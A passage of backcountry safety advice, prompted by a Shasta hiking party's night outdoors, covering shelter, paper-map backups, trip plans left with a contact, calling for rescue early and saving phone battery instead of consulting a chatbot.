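The Shasta party's night outdoors shows why hikers need to carry shelter and warm clothing even when they plan to be back for lunch. Hikers who navigate by phone also need a backup that doesn't depend on the same battery, and a paper map is the simplest.

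AdventureSmart also asks hikers to leave a trip plan with someone they trust. The plan should give the names of the people going, the specific trail and any alternatives, the expected return time, and the time at which the contact should call 911. An entry as vague as "hiking on the North Shore" leaves a search manager with dozens of valleys to consider. A hiker who changes the route at the trailhead, perhaps on a chatbot's suggestion, should text the new route to the contact before losing signal.

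Hikers who are lost or stuck should stop, call for help early and stay where they are unless rescuers tell them to move. Calling at 3 p.m. gives a helicopter crew a chance to arrive in daylight. After calling, hikers should save their phone battery for the search team, put on every warm layer and leave the chatbot closed.
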